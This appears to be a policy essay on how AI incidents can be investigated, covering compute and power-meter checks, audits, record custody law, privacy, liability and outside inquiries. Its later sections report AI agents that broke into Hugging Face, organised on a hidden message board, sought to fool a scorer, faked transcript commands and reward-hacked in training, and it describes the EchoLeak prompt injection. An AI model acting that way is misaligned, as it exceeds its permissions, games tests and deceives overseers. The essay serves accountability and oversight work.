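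The totals rarely match exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer might honestly declare 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A small run can also go unnoticed. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a log that accounts for 99% of them leaves 7,200 unexplained, far more than anyone needs to fine-tune a small model on a few thousand examples. Compute accounting comes from work on international treaties, which is concerned with huge secret runs, but many incidents could have a much smaller cause. For a firm like the one in the hospital case, the cloud host's bill may be more useful, because it comes from another company and may list individual jobs.

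Electricity use is another independent source of evidence. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication between chips, which creates a rhythm in a data centre's power consumption. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computing power to reach the same result.

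*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a related method on one real chip, using a model with 168 million parameters. The method records readings from a sensor on the power cable during declared work, then flags any later readings that don't match. It caught at least 99.9% of the short periods that contained undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work, the method can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

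Neither method identifies the data used in a run or the run's purpose. A power reading might show that the firm trained something on a Saturday night for which its log has no entry, but an investigator would still have to ask what it was.

### Spot audits

Auditors can discourage cheating by checking only a random sample of a log. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the developer keep the records and the verifier hold only their hashes. The verifier can then demand a random sample of the records to check in a secure environment. A developer who cheats has to avoid detection every time, so even a modest chance of being caught may deter cheating if the penalty is high. Cankaya also warns that a mismatch could come from a hardware error or a software bug. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches,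 or a cheating developer could blame every one on a malfunction.

Random checks are good at detecting widespread falsification. If 1% of entries are false, checking 300 at random will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. If only 250 entries in 10 billion are false, the same check has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of finding one. After an incident, an investigator can do much better by checking the entries connected with the harmful output.

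A sample drawn from the log can't include entries that nobody made, so an auditor testing for completeness has to start from other records and work back to the log. Financial auditors do this when they take a delivery note from a warehouse and look for the matching invoice in the accounts. An AI auditor could take a model version that customers have used, a job on a cloud bill or a meeting in a tester's calendar, and ask for the matching log entry. In the hospital case, a calendar might show a meeting on 11 January about returning nurses, the day before the manager's note. If the log has no record of that meeting, the investigator can tell from the calendar whom to ask about it.

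## Requiring records while the provider keeps them

An auditor who finds the meeting in a tester's calendar still needs a right to ask about it, because the firm owns the calendar, the log and the computers that store them, and could refuse to answer. A law could require the firm to answer while letting it keep all three, because owning a record, storing it and deciding who may read it are separate matters.

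### Five legal relations

- The duty to record obliges someone to create a record. In the hospital case, the firm would have to log how many CVs its cleaning script removed.
- The preservation duty, which stops deletion after an incident, covers any relevant record, whether or not a law required it in the first place.
- Custody is physical or technical control. Whoever has custody can usually copy, lose or delete the record.
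- The right to inspect lets someone read a record, or demand answers based on it, under stated conditions.
- Ownership is the right to use or sell a record and to exclude others from it, subject to any rights that other people have in its contents.

A legislature can separately change who must log and keep records, who holds them, who owns them and who may read them. Requiring the firm to log its removals doesn't give anyone else a right to read the log. If the hospital complains and the law stops further deletion, the firm still has the files. If the firm moves its archive to a cloud host, the host holds the records but the firm still owns them. An equality regulator could gain the right to read one decision record at the firm's office without taking a copy. If a competitor buys the firm, the records change owner, so the law should say that the duties pass to the buyer.

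Ownership is the least clear-cut of the five. The firm holds the CVs it trained on, but the applicants have data protection rights over them, and authors usually keep the copyright in text that a developer collects from the web. A logging law would do better to leave existing rights as they are than to declare that the provider owns everything in its archive.

### Flight recorders

US aviation rules divide ownership, custody and access between an airline and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliners to carry recorders. After an accident, according to eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, the operator must preserve the recorders and all records of the aircraft's operation and maintenance until the Board takes custody or releases them. The 1997 wording of the Code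 of Federal Regulations' *Access to and release of wreckage, records, mail, and cargo* allows access only to the Board's investigators and people authorised by the investigator in charge. The Board returns the material when it no longer needs it. The airline, or the company leasing the aircraft to it, owns the recorder throughout.

Federal law bars the Board from publishing cockpit audio, although it can publish the parts of a transcript it considers relevant. Under FAA rules, the agency also doesn't use the voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. Without these limits, pilots would have good reason to object to a microphone in the cockpit.

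These rules still failed to save some of the evidence in January 2024, when a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. The gap in the development records was worse. Workers had opened the panel at Boeing's factory months earlier, and Boeing could not find a record of that work. The NTSB established that four bolts were missing from the panel, relying partly on a photo that Boeing employees had sent each other, but it could not establish from the records who had removed them.

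The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. An aircraft crash is obvious when it happens, but the hospital might take a year to notice that its tool rejects returning nurses. A duty to preserve records that starts when the accident is noticed would then come too late for logs kept for only six months. A flight recorder also records the flight itself, so it is more like a runtime log than a data manifest. Boeing's missing paperwork is a closer match for development records, and the recorder rules did nothing to ensure that it was created. Custody is easier with AI, because an investigator could copy the developer's files and leave the originals in use, whereas the NTSB has to take the recorder away.

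### Crash data in cars

Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Others normally need that person's consent or a court's permission to access the data. The exceptions include federal safety investigations, emergency medical care, and safety research that doesn't reveal who the owner is.

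A separate regulation, Part 563, sets out what the recorders must capture. Carmakers don't have to fit a recorder, but any they do fit must capture 15 standard items, such as speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. If an airbag goes off, the recorder must lock the data against overwriting. The carmaker must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale, so owners don't depend on the manufacturer to read it.

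An AI standard could include the same fixed fields, readable format and automatic lock. A complaint of serious harm could suspend deletion of the logs for the model version involved, before anyone decides whether the complaint is justified.

The ownership rule is harder to apply to AI records. A crash recorder describes one car, so ownership of its data is easy to assign. The hospital could reasonably own the log of its own applicants' scores, but version 4.2's training set affects every customer's results, and no customer has a better claim to it than another. The recorder also contains nothing about how the carmaker designed the brakes, so an investigator who suspects a design fault has to get the design records from the manufacturer under other rules.

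### Brokers' records

US securities rules are the closest precedent, because they cover years of ordinary business rather than the seconds around an accident. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to keep business messages for three years and the main trading records for six. A firm can use storage that prevents overwriting, or a system with an audit trail that would let an examiner recreate altered or deleted records. The SEC can examine the records at any time without showing that anything has gone wrong.

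Many brokers pay another company to store their records. That company normally has to sign an undertaking for the SEC stating that the records belong to the broker and that the company will let the SEC examine them.

The duty to record is the weak point. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million because its staff, including senior supervisors, had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp, and the firm had kept no copies. AI developers could also discuss a tester's warning in messages their company doesn't keep. But the penalty shows that a regulator can punish a firm for not keeping messages, even without knowing what most of them said.

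A trade is much easier to define than a development decision because it has a price, a quantity and a time. The customer and the exchange also have records of it, whereas a developer that changes the weight of a reward signal may have the only record of the change. The SEC can also bar a firm from the securities business, but most AI developers need no licence to operate.

### Microsoft's security logs

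In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department. The department noticed first, because it paid for a more expensive service that logged when someone opened a message, which the standard service did not. In July 2023, under pressure from the US government, Microsoft said it would give more customers these logs at no extra charge and extend the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

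The only change was the right to inspect the events, which Microsoft had already been recording and continued to store. No new law required it to share them. This suggests that a fairly easy first step for AI is to let deployers see the runtime logs of their own use, with the exact model version and system settings. The hospital might then notice that its scores changed on the day the firm installed an update.

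The case also shows that wider access to customers' logs can't replace internal records that the provider hasn't kept. Customers learned who had opened their email but not how the hackers had obtained the key, and Microsoft couldn't explain that either. In September 2023 it suggested that the key had leaked in a file saved after a system crash, but said it no longer had logs that would prove the theft. Six months later it said it had found no crash file containing the key.

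| Regime | Duty to record | Preservation | Custody | Right to inspect | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Airline | Airline, until the NTSB takes over or releases the records | Airline, then the NTSB for a time | NTSB staff and people they authorise | Airline or lessor |
| Car recorders | Standard items, if the carmaker fits a recorder | Automatic lock after an airbag deploys | Whoever has the car | Owner or lessee; others with consent, by court order or under a listed exception | Owner or lessee |
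| Brokers' records | Broker | Three or six years for most records | Broker or storage company | SEC, at any time | Broker |
| Microsoft's logs | Microsoft's own choice | 180 days as standard | Microsoft | Customers, for their own accounts | Left to contracts |

### Options for AI, from least to most intrusive

Under **sealed retention**, the provider stores the required records, and nobody else may read them unless an incident occurs. A notice from a deployer, an injured person or an authority then triggers the duty to preserve them. This option costs little and exposes nothing, but to learn anything from the records, an investigator needs a further right.

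**Answers on request.** An authority asks the provider for information, and the provider searches its own records and replies. Article 21 of the EU AI Act works largely this way. On a reasoned request, the provider of a high-risk system must hand over the documentation that demonstrates compliance and give access to the automatic logs under its control. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documentation, and any further information it needs to judge compliance, from providers of general-purpose models. The authority depends on the provider to search honestly and may be unable to tell whether an answer is complete.

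A **third-party custodian** is an independent company that holds a copy of the records and releases it when agreed conditions are met. The provider can then no longer destroy every copy, and its secrets stay protected as long as the records are encrypted. The AI Act has no such arrangement. The contractors that store brokers' records are similar, but the broker chooses and pays them.

**Authorities can inspect the material themselves.** Article 74 gives national authorities full access, remotely if necessary, to the documentation and the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other checks insufficient. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model directly, through an interface or other technical means, including source code, if the information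 it requested was not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The article doesn't list training data, so the Commission would probably have to request it under Article 91.

**Resident evaluators** are officials who work inside the company full time, as federal inspectors do at US nuclear plants. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

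Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets in everything they obtain under the Act, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it.

The hospital's investigator could learn a lot under Article 74 if the firm still had the CVs. Resident evaluators would add little, since nobody would station officials at a small software firm and the draft covers only frontier models. Even at a frontier lab, an evaluator who tests finished models could miss the reward settings that explain their behaviour. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises incident reporting, more transparency and "strong government oversight and due process", but does not mention development records. If the final text lets evaluators test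 models but not read training logs, it will help more with preventing incidents than with explaining them.

Evaluators inside the company also have to be independent of both the company and the government in power. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, to report informally to a White House office. A developer might reasonably fear that its records would be shared more widely than the law was meant to allow, and the public might fear that a favoured company would get an easier inspection.

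Government capacity also matters. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. It adds that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. With tens of thousands of hiring tools and other high-risk systems, however, only sealed retention and answers on request could cover every provider, with inspection reserved for incidents where the answers are inconsistent.

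### Trade secrets

A developer's reward settings and data mixture may be worth more than its source code. A competitor that saw them could skip years of experiments, and a court order could not remove that knowledge. Officials sometimes leave to work for competitors, and an agency that collects records from every leading lab would be an obvious target for spies. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential.

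These are all arguments against disclosure, which a duty to record does not require. The developer can record how much each reward signal counts and keep the file on its own server. If an incident leads to an inspection, officials can read the file on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. An official may still remember a useful number, but that risk is small compared with what employees already take with them when they leave for a competitor, and it arises only in the few cases that reach inspection.

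The objection is much stronger against routine copying to a central archive, because an authority that needs one fine-tuning set has no reason to collect every provider's.

### User privacy and zero data retention

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes. A hospital may choose zero data retention so that patients' details don't remain on a provider's computers, and a law that forced the provider to store them would remove that protection. Stored conversations can also be drawn into disputes that have nothing to do with an incident. In copyright cases, for example, courts have ordered developers to keep logs they would have deleted.

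Most of the records that life-cycle logging would add contain no customer prompts. The firm's cleaning script, test results and release decision would be available even if every customer had chosen zero data retention. Zero data retention does conflict with runtime logging, but the duty to keep runtime logs can fall on the deployer, which usually has to keep patient or job-application records anyway.

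The provider could still help to prove what its model did. For each request, it would keep a receipt with the time, the model version, the version of the system prompt, and a hash of the input and output. Take the drug-dose case:

1. When the chatbot answers, the provider's software adds a long random number to the text, hashes the result and stores the hash. It sends the random number to the hospital and keeps no copy of the number or the text.
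2. The hospital stores the conversation and the number in the patient's file.
3. After the patient falls ill, the hospital gives both to the investigator, who hashes them and compares the result with the provider's receipt.
4. If they match, version 7.3 gave that answer at that time. The hospital can't have altered the text, and the provider can't deny it.

Without the hospital's copy, the receipt shows little more than that somebody made a request, so the scheme fails if the hospital deletes that copy. It also does not help people who use a chatbot at home and keep no records. For them, the provider would have to store conversations for a limited period or accept that some harms will leave no record. Robinson notes that the exceptions to zero data retention already vary by provider and service. A standard could define one set of exceptions and specify whether receipts are allowed, so that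 customers know what they are buying.

### Security of the stored logs

Stored logs can be stolen or leaked. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Longer retention periods mean that each breach exposes more, since a log deleted after a month can't be leaked later. Giving a custodian a copy also creates a second place to attack.

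This is a good reason to limit the personal data in the archive and to keep it apart from development records. A leaked manifest of web addresses and fingerprints would embarrass few users. For sensitive logs, the developer can encrypt the file and split the key into three parts, any two of which will open it. If the provider, a custodian and a regulator each hold one part, a thief who breaks into only one of them can't read the log, and the provider can't read old conversations on its own. The log can still be opened if one of the three loses its part. The arrangement adds cost and delay, which is acceptable for an archive that people seldom open but not for a log that engineers use every day.

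Encryption doesn't stop deletion. The custodian would need a copy of the encrypted log as well as part of the key.

### Legal privilege

Companies need to be able to ask their lawyers frank questions. If a developer's request for advice on a risky release could later appear in court, staff might stop asking, and the release would go ahead with less thought. Lawyers could also object that a compulsory decision record forces the company to produce evidence for its opponents.

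In the US, however, the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer, not the facts in them. Emailing a tester's scores to the legal department doesn't make the scores privileged. A standard can therefore require a company to record the scores, the options and the decision, and let it keep the legal advice in a separate file. The log should note that the advice exists and who asked for it. Otherwise, the company could explain any gap in the log by saying it consulted counsel.

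Reports of investigations after an incident are harder to obtain, because a company may hire its technical experts through a law firm so that it can claim their report is legally protected from disclosure. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank tried to withhold such a report from customers who were suing it. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020 because it would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A legal duty to investigate would make the case for disclosure easier to win, since a company can hardly say that it wrote a compulsory report only for its lawyers.

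### The incentive not to write things down

The most serious objection is that a duty to record may reduce what people record. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read every message will write bland decision records and raise doubts by phone, and the company might know less about its own models than it did before.

*Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), argues that good documentation can lower a developer's liability. It cites nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough governance records reduced liability and made insurance easier to get. It also cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's operator at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. A court could similarly decide that a careful AI developer would have kept records that its competitors don't keep.

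That argument works for developers whose records show they were careful. It is less persuasive for a developer that received a clear warning and released the model anyway, the kind investigators most need to understand. Kierans and colleagues themselves describe how Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster, practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while complying with formal procedures.

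Invented figures can illustrate the incentive to delete records. Suppose the patient in the drug-dose case sues. If the developer kept a tester's warning about misread decimals, it will pay $20 million. If it deleted the warning, the patient probably can't prove negligence, and the developer will pay $4 million on average. Deleting saves $16 million. If courts assume the worst about missing records in half of such cases, the average payment after deletion rises to $12 million, and deleting still saves $8 million. To remove the incentive, the law would need to impose a penalty of at least $8 million for missing records, or provide a benefit of the same size for keeping them. California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is far smaller.

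### Safe harbours and adverse inferences

A safe harbour rewards a company for keeping records, usually by limiting its liability. An adverse inference penalises a party that loses evidence by letting a court assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a broad safe harbour. Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and would in return be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap, like the one the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set for US nuclear operators, could encourage AI labs to document their work, but note that a cap does not limit the harm itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, by contrast, wants liability for severe harms, with no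 blanket safe harbour.

Ball's proposal wouldn't obviously help an investigator, because it protects developers against claims over customers' misuse, and development records matter most when the developer is at fault. A narrower rule would fit better. It would let the plaintiff use a decision record to prove what happened, but not use the fact that someone wrote down a doubt as grounds for punitive damages. The FAA has made a similar promise in aviation not to use cockpit recordings against pilots.

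Prosecutors already offer companies a mild reward for finding, fixing and reporting problems. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the Justice Department's December memo as saying that when a company detects a problem, repairs it promptly and reports itself, this can "strongly support" a finding that its controls worked. The Department of Justice (2026) describes the guidance as covering companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI systems, so a developer could benefit too. But prosecutors decide whether to give the reward, and it only matters if there is a criminal case.

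US courts restrict the use of adverse inferences. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. The rule also applies only to records that the company should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. A developer that routinely deletes all test transcripts after 30 days would probably not face an adverse inference.

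A legal duty to keep records could change this, but perhaps not automatically. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a school board had destroyed hiring notes that a federal regulation required it to keep. An appeals court held that the violation could justify an inference against the board, even without proof that the board expected a lawsuit. The case predates the current rule on electronic records, whose drafters warned that a duty to keep something for other reasons isn't necessarily a duty to keep it for a lawsuit. An AI logging law should therefore state the inference explicitly. For example, if a required record is missing, the law could require the developer to prove that the matter the record covered did not contribute to the harm.

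The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some harms. It covers software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so the patient in the drug-dose case could use it and the nurse couldn't. The order applies only to evidence at the company's disposal, so courts will have to decide what happens when the company deleted that evidence years ago.

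The two tools work best together. If courts only draw the inference, employees are left afraid to write anything candid. A safe harbour eases that fear, but without the inference the worst developers can decline it and delete their files. In the invented example, an inference in half of cases and a rule that cuts the payment from $20 million to $12 million would make keeping the warning no more expensive than deleting it. The patient would receive $8 million less than a full award, but three times the average payment when the developer deletes the warning and no court draws the inference. A fine for missing records would avoid that loss to the patient, though it would do less to encourage candour.

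Liability that doesn't depend on fault might avoid much of the problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, a tester's warning adds little to what the developer owes, so the developer has less reason to destroy it.

### Whether records left with the provider can hold it to account

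Many critics would say that this leaves the provider in control of the evidence about its own conduct. The provider decides what to record, how to describe it and when to tell anyone. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board, and that company officials knew for weeks without disclosing it. A duty to preserve records could have saved every log of the event, but nobody outside the company would have known to ask for them.

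Outside checks often depend on the company as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims for AI systems rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which will give outsiders some access but leave the hiring to the developers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also warns in its title against assuming that access will produce useful findings.

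The critics are right that sealed retention alone protects only the provider if nobody outside can start an investigation. Their case is weaker if they conclude that someone other than the provider must hold the records. US brokers keep their own records, and the SEC holds them to account because it can examine those records without waiting for a scandal and can fine firms for missing records. Moving the logs wouldn't have exposed the German incident unless the new custodian had searched them, and Anthropic needed an automated scan to search its own logs.

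A custodian can prevent the loss of records when a provider destroys its files and accepts the penalty, which inspection rights can't do. A developer facing billions in claims may find the fine cheaper. The records most worth protecting against this, which are decision records, settings, test results and the data manifest, are also among the smallest. They would total a few terabytes even for a large developer, so the provider could send an encrypted copy to a custodian every night and keep the training data and saved models where they are.

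## What outside investigators can establish without the raw logs

Most people who investigate an AI incident, such as victims, customers and journalists, have no legal power to inspect anything, so they usually have to work without the provider's logs. They can study their own evidence, test the same version of the model, question the provider, check its answers against any digital fingerprints of its records that it deposited earlier, or persuade it to let someone read the records under supervision. A break-in at Hugging Face, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot and the copyright suits against OpenAI show how much these methods can establish.

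### What Hugging Face found on its own

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company noticed the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. Its staff used AI tools to turn a log of more than 17,000 events into a timeline within hours. They worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, distinguished real damage from decoys, and found no sign of tampering with public models. They also concluded, correctly, that an autonomous system had run the attack from start to finish.

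Hugging Face couldn't tell which model the agents ran on. It considered a commercial model whose user had bypassed its safeguards and an open model that had none, but neither was right. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents ran on its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. Outside investigators can only choose between explanations they have thought of, and few people would have thought of a developer's own test.

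Hugging Face later published a longer reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The company rebuilt them from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they were using as a base, and checked those logs against its own. It had retrieved the agents' logs while fighting off the attack, which was partly luck, since a more careful intruder would have left less behind. By then OpenAI was also contributing to the post-mortem, so the reconstruction isn't Hugging Face's work alone.

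Hugging Face could only infer the agents' motive. It reasonably believed that they wanted to steal the answers to the test they were taking, because the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests. Investigators who later read the agents' reasoning concluded instead that the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of starting to work together, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An agent with either motive would have gone after much the same files, so investigators could hardly have told the two motives apart from a log of its actions.

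### What only OpenAI could supply

The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. After an internal alert the day before, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It also reported finding the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. An attacker could have planted that name as a decoy, but the matching credentials are much harder to explain that way.

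In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The report also covers events that left no trace at Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same hacking test. Staff found that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over that service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

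OpenAI could also search the stored reasoning from earlier training runs. It found that cheating had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. The test itself made the problem worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

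Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, but the causes OpenAI describes go back to May or earlier, so even skilled investigators would not have found them in the later evidence.

### How much a provider's answers are worth

OpenAI's account is detailed and often unflattering, which makes it more believable. But outsiders have to take most of it on trust, and it changed over five weeks. The first announcement referred to a "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI added that the model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. The first announcement also left out the June and early July warnings, so people relying on it would not have known to ask about them.

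One of the gaps remaining in August was the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI's report left it out, and the company did not respond to a question about it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A spokesperson responded to Hawley and another senator by pointing to the report OpenAI had already published (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight broke state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging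 Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

Investigators can learn more by requesting specific records than by asking general questions. If they ask whether anyone knew about the problem, a company can truthfully answer that its leaders didn't understand its significance. The company will find it harder to be vague if they request every alert linked to this test since 1 May, with the time, who reviewed it and what they decided. Investigators can check parts of that list against other organizations' records. For instance, if Hugging Face had sent OpenAI a complaint on a certain day, the list should include it. They still can't detect an alert that the company leaves out and that nobody outside the company saw.

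### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders read some of the records. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at its offices for six days in July and August. They describe the arrangement in unusual detail in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They read messages from the agents' board, interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

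The visit established several facts that neither Hugging Face nor a press release could have. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The revised motive also comes from the visit, and it doesn't quite match OpenAI's own report, published the same day, which still describes the models as trying to steal solutions.

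The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. At first they got about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. Some of these were also in the first set. To test whether anything important was still missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outsider can use this method whenever two sets of records describe the same events, though here both sets came from OpenAI.

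Even the raw records contained false entries, because some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, included such a substitution. All the substitutions that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but the team couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but a reader who has seen neither log can't tell.

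The investigators also had far too much to read, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, and used an estimated $400,000 of computing. They caught the model making mistakes and taking too charitable a view of the agents it was reading about, and they say they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also made errors themselves. For example, until their third visit they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project, when it was the name of an agent.

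OpenAI chose the dates of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they made some judgement calls in drafting partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

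The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI handled its own investigation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it wasn't part of their task. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The visit gave good independent evidence of what the agents did and why they said they did it, but outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of the warnings in June and the rewards in training.

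### Testing the same version

Investigators can test a system without access to its logs. For example, anyone who can still use version 4.2 of the hospital's scoring tool can check how a career gap affects its scores without the firm's help.

Investigators mostly couldn't take this route in the Hugging Face case. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI had restricted access to it so tightly that even Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the most direct test of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to the public, though not in the form that took part in the attack. OpenAI later found that its normal system prompt and surrounding software can make the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test.

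A reduction of that size could easily mislead an outside tester. Suppose the bare model misbehaves in 10% of runs and the public product in 0.1%. Someone who tries the product 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would be right to conclude that the product is fairly safe, but they would learn little about what the model did in July. To reproduce an incident, the tester needs the system prompt, tools and time limits as well as the model.

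### EchoLeak

A test can also work perfectly without establishing the cause. In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Ezell and colleagues discuss. They had the malicious email, the leaked data and a demonstration that the email led to the leak. Because they were only testing the system, their demonstration was a near miss.

The cause inside Copilot was less clear. The model might have misread the email or knowingly followed its instructions, the software that screens incoming text might have missed those instructions, or Copilot might have had access to more data than it needed. More than one of these explanations could be true, and each calls for a different repair.

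Further tests could have narrowed down the possible explanations. A researcher could show the model the attack email and ask whether it looked suspicious. A "yes" would show that the model could recognise the trick, but not that it had done so during the attack. The researcher could also give Copilot less access. If the leak stopped, that would identify a good repair without explaining why the model obeyed. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders could no longer run these tests on the old version once Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

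The victim's records would add little in a case like this. A company that received such an email could find it in its archive and perhaps trace where the data went, but Microsoft would hold the record of the model's reasoning, if anyone had kept one.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

In the copyright suits against OpenAI, outsiders can ask a court to order disclosure. The *New York Times*, other publishers and groups of authors accuse the company of training models on their work without permission. They want to know whether their work was in the training data, how often ChatGPT reproduces it, and whether OpenAI knew it was breaking the law. An incident investigator would ask similar questions.

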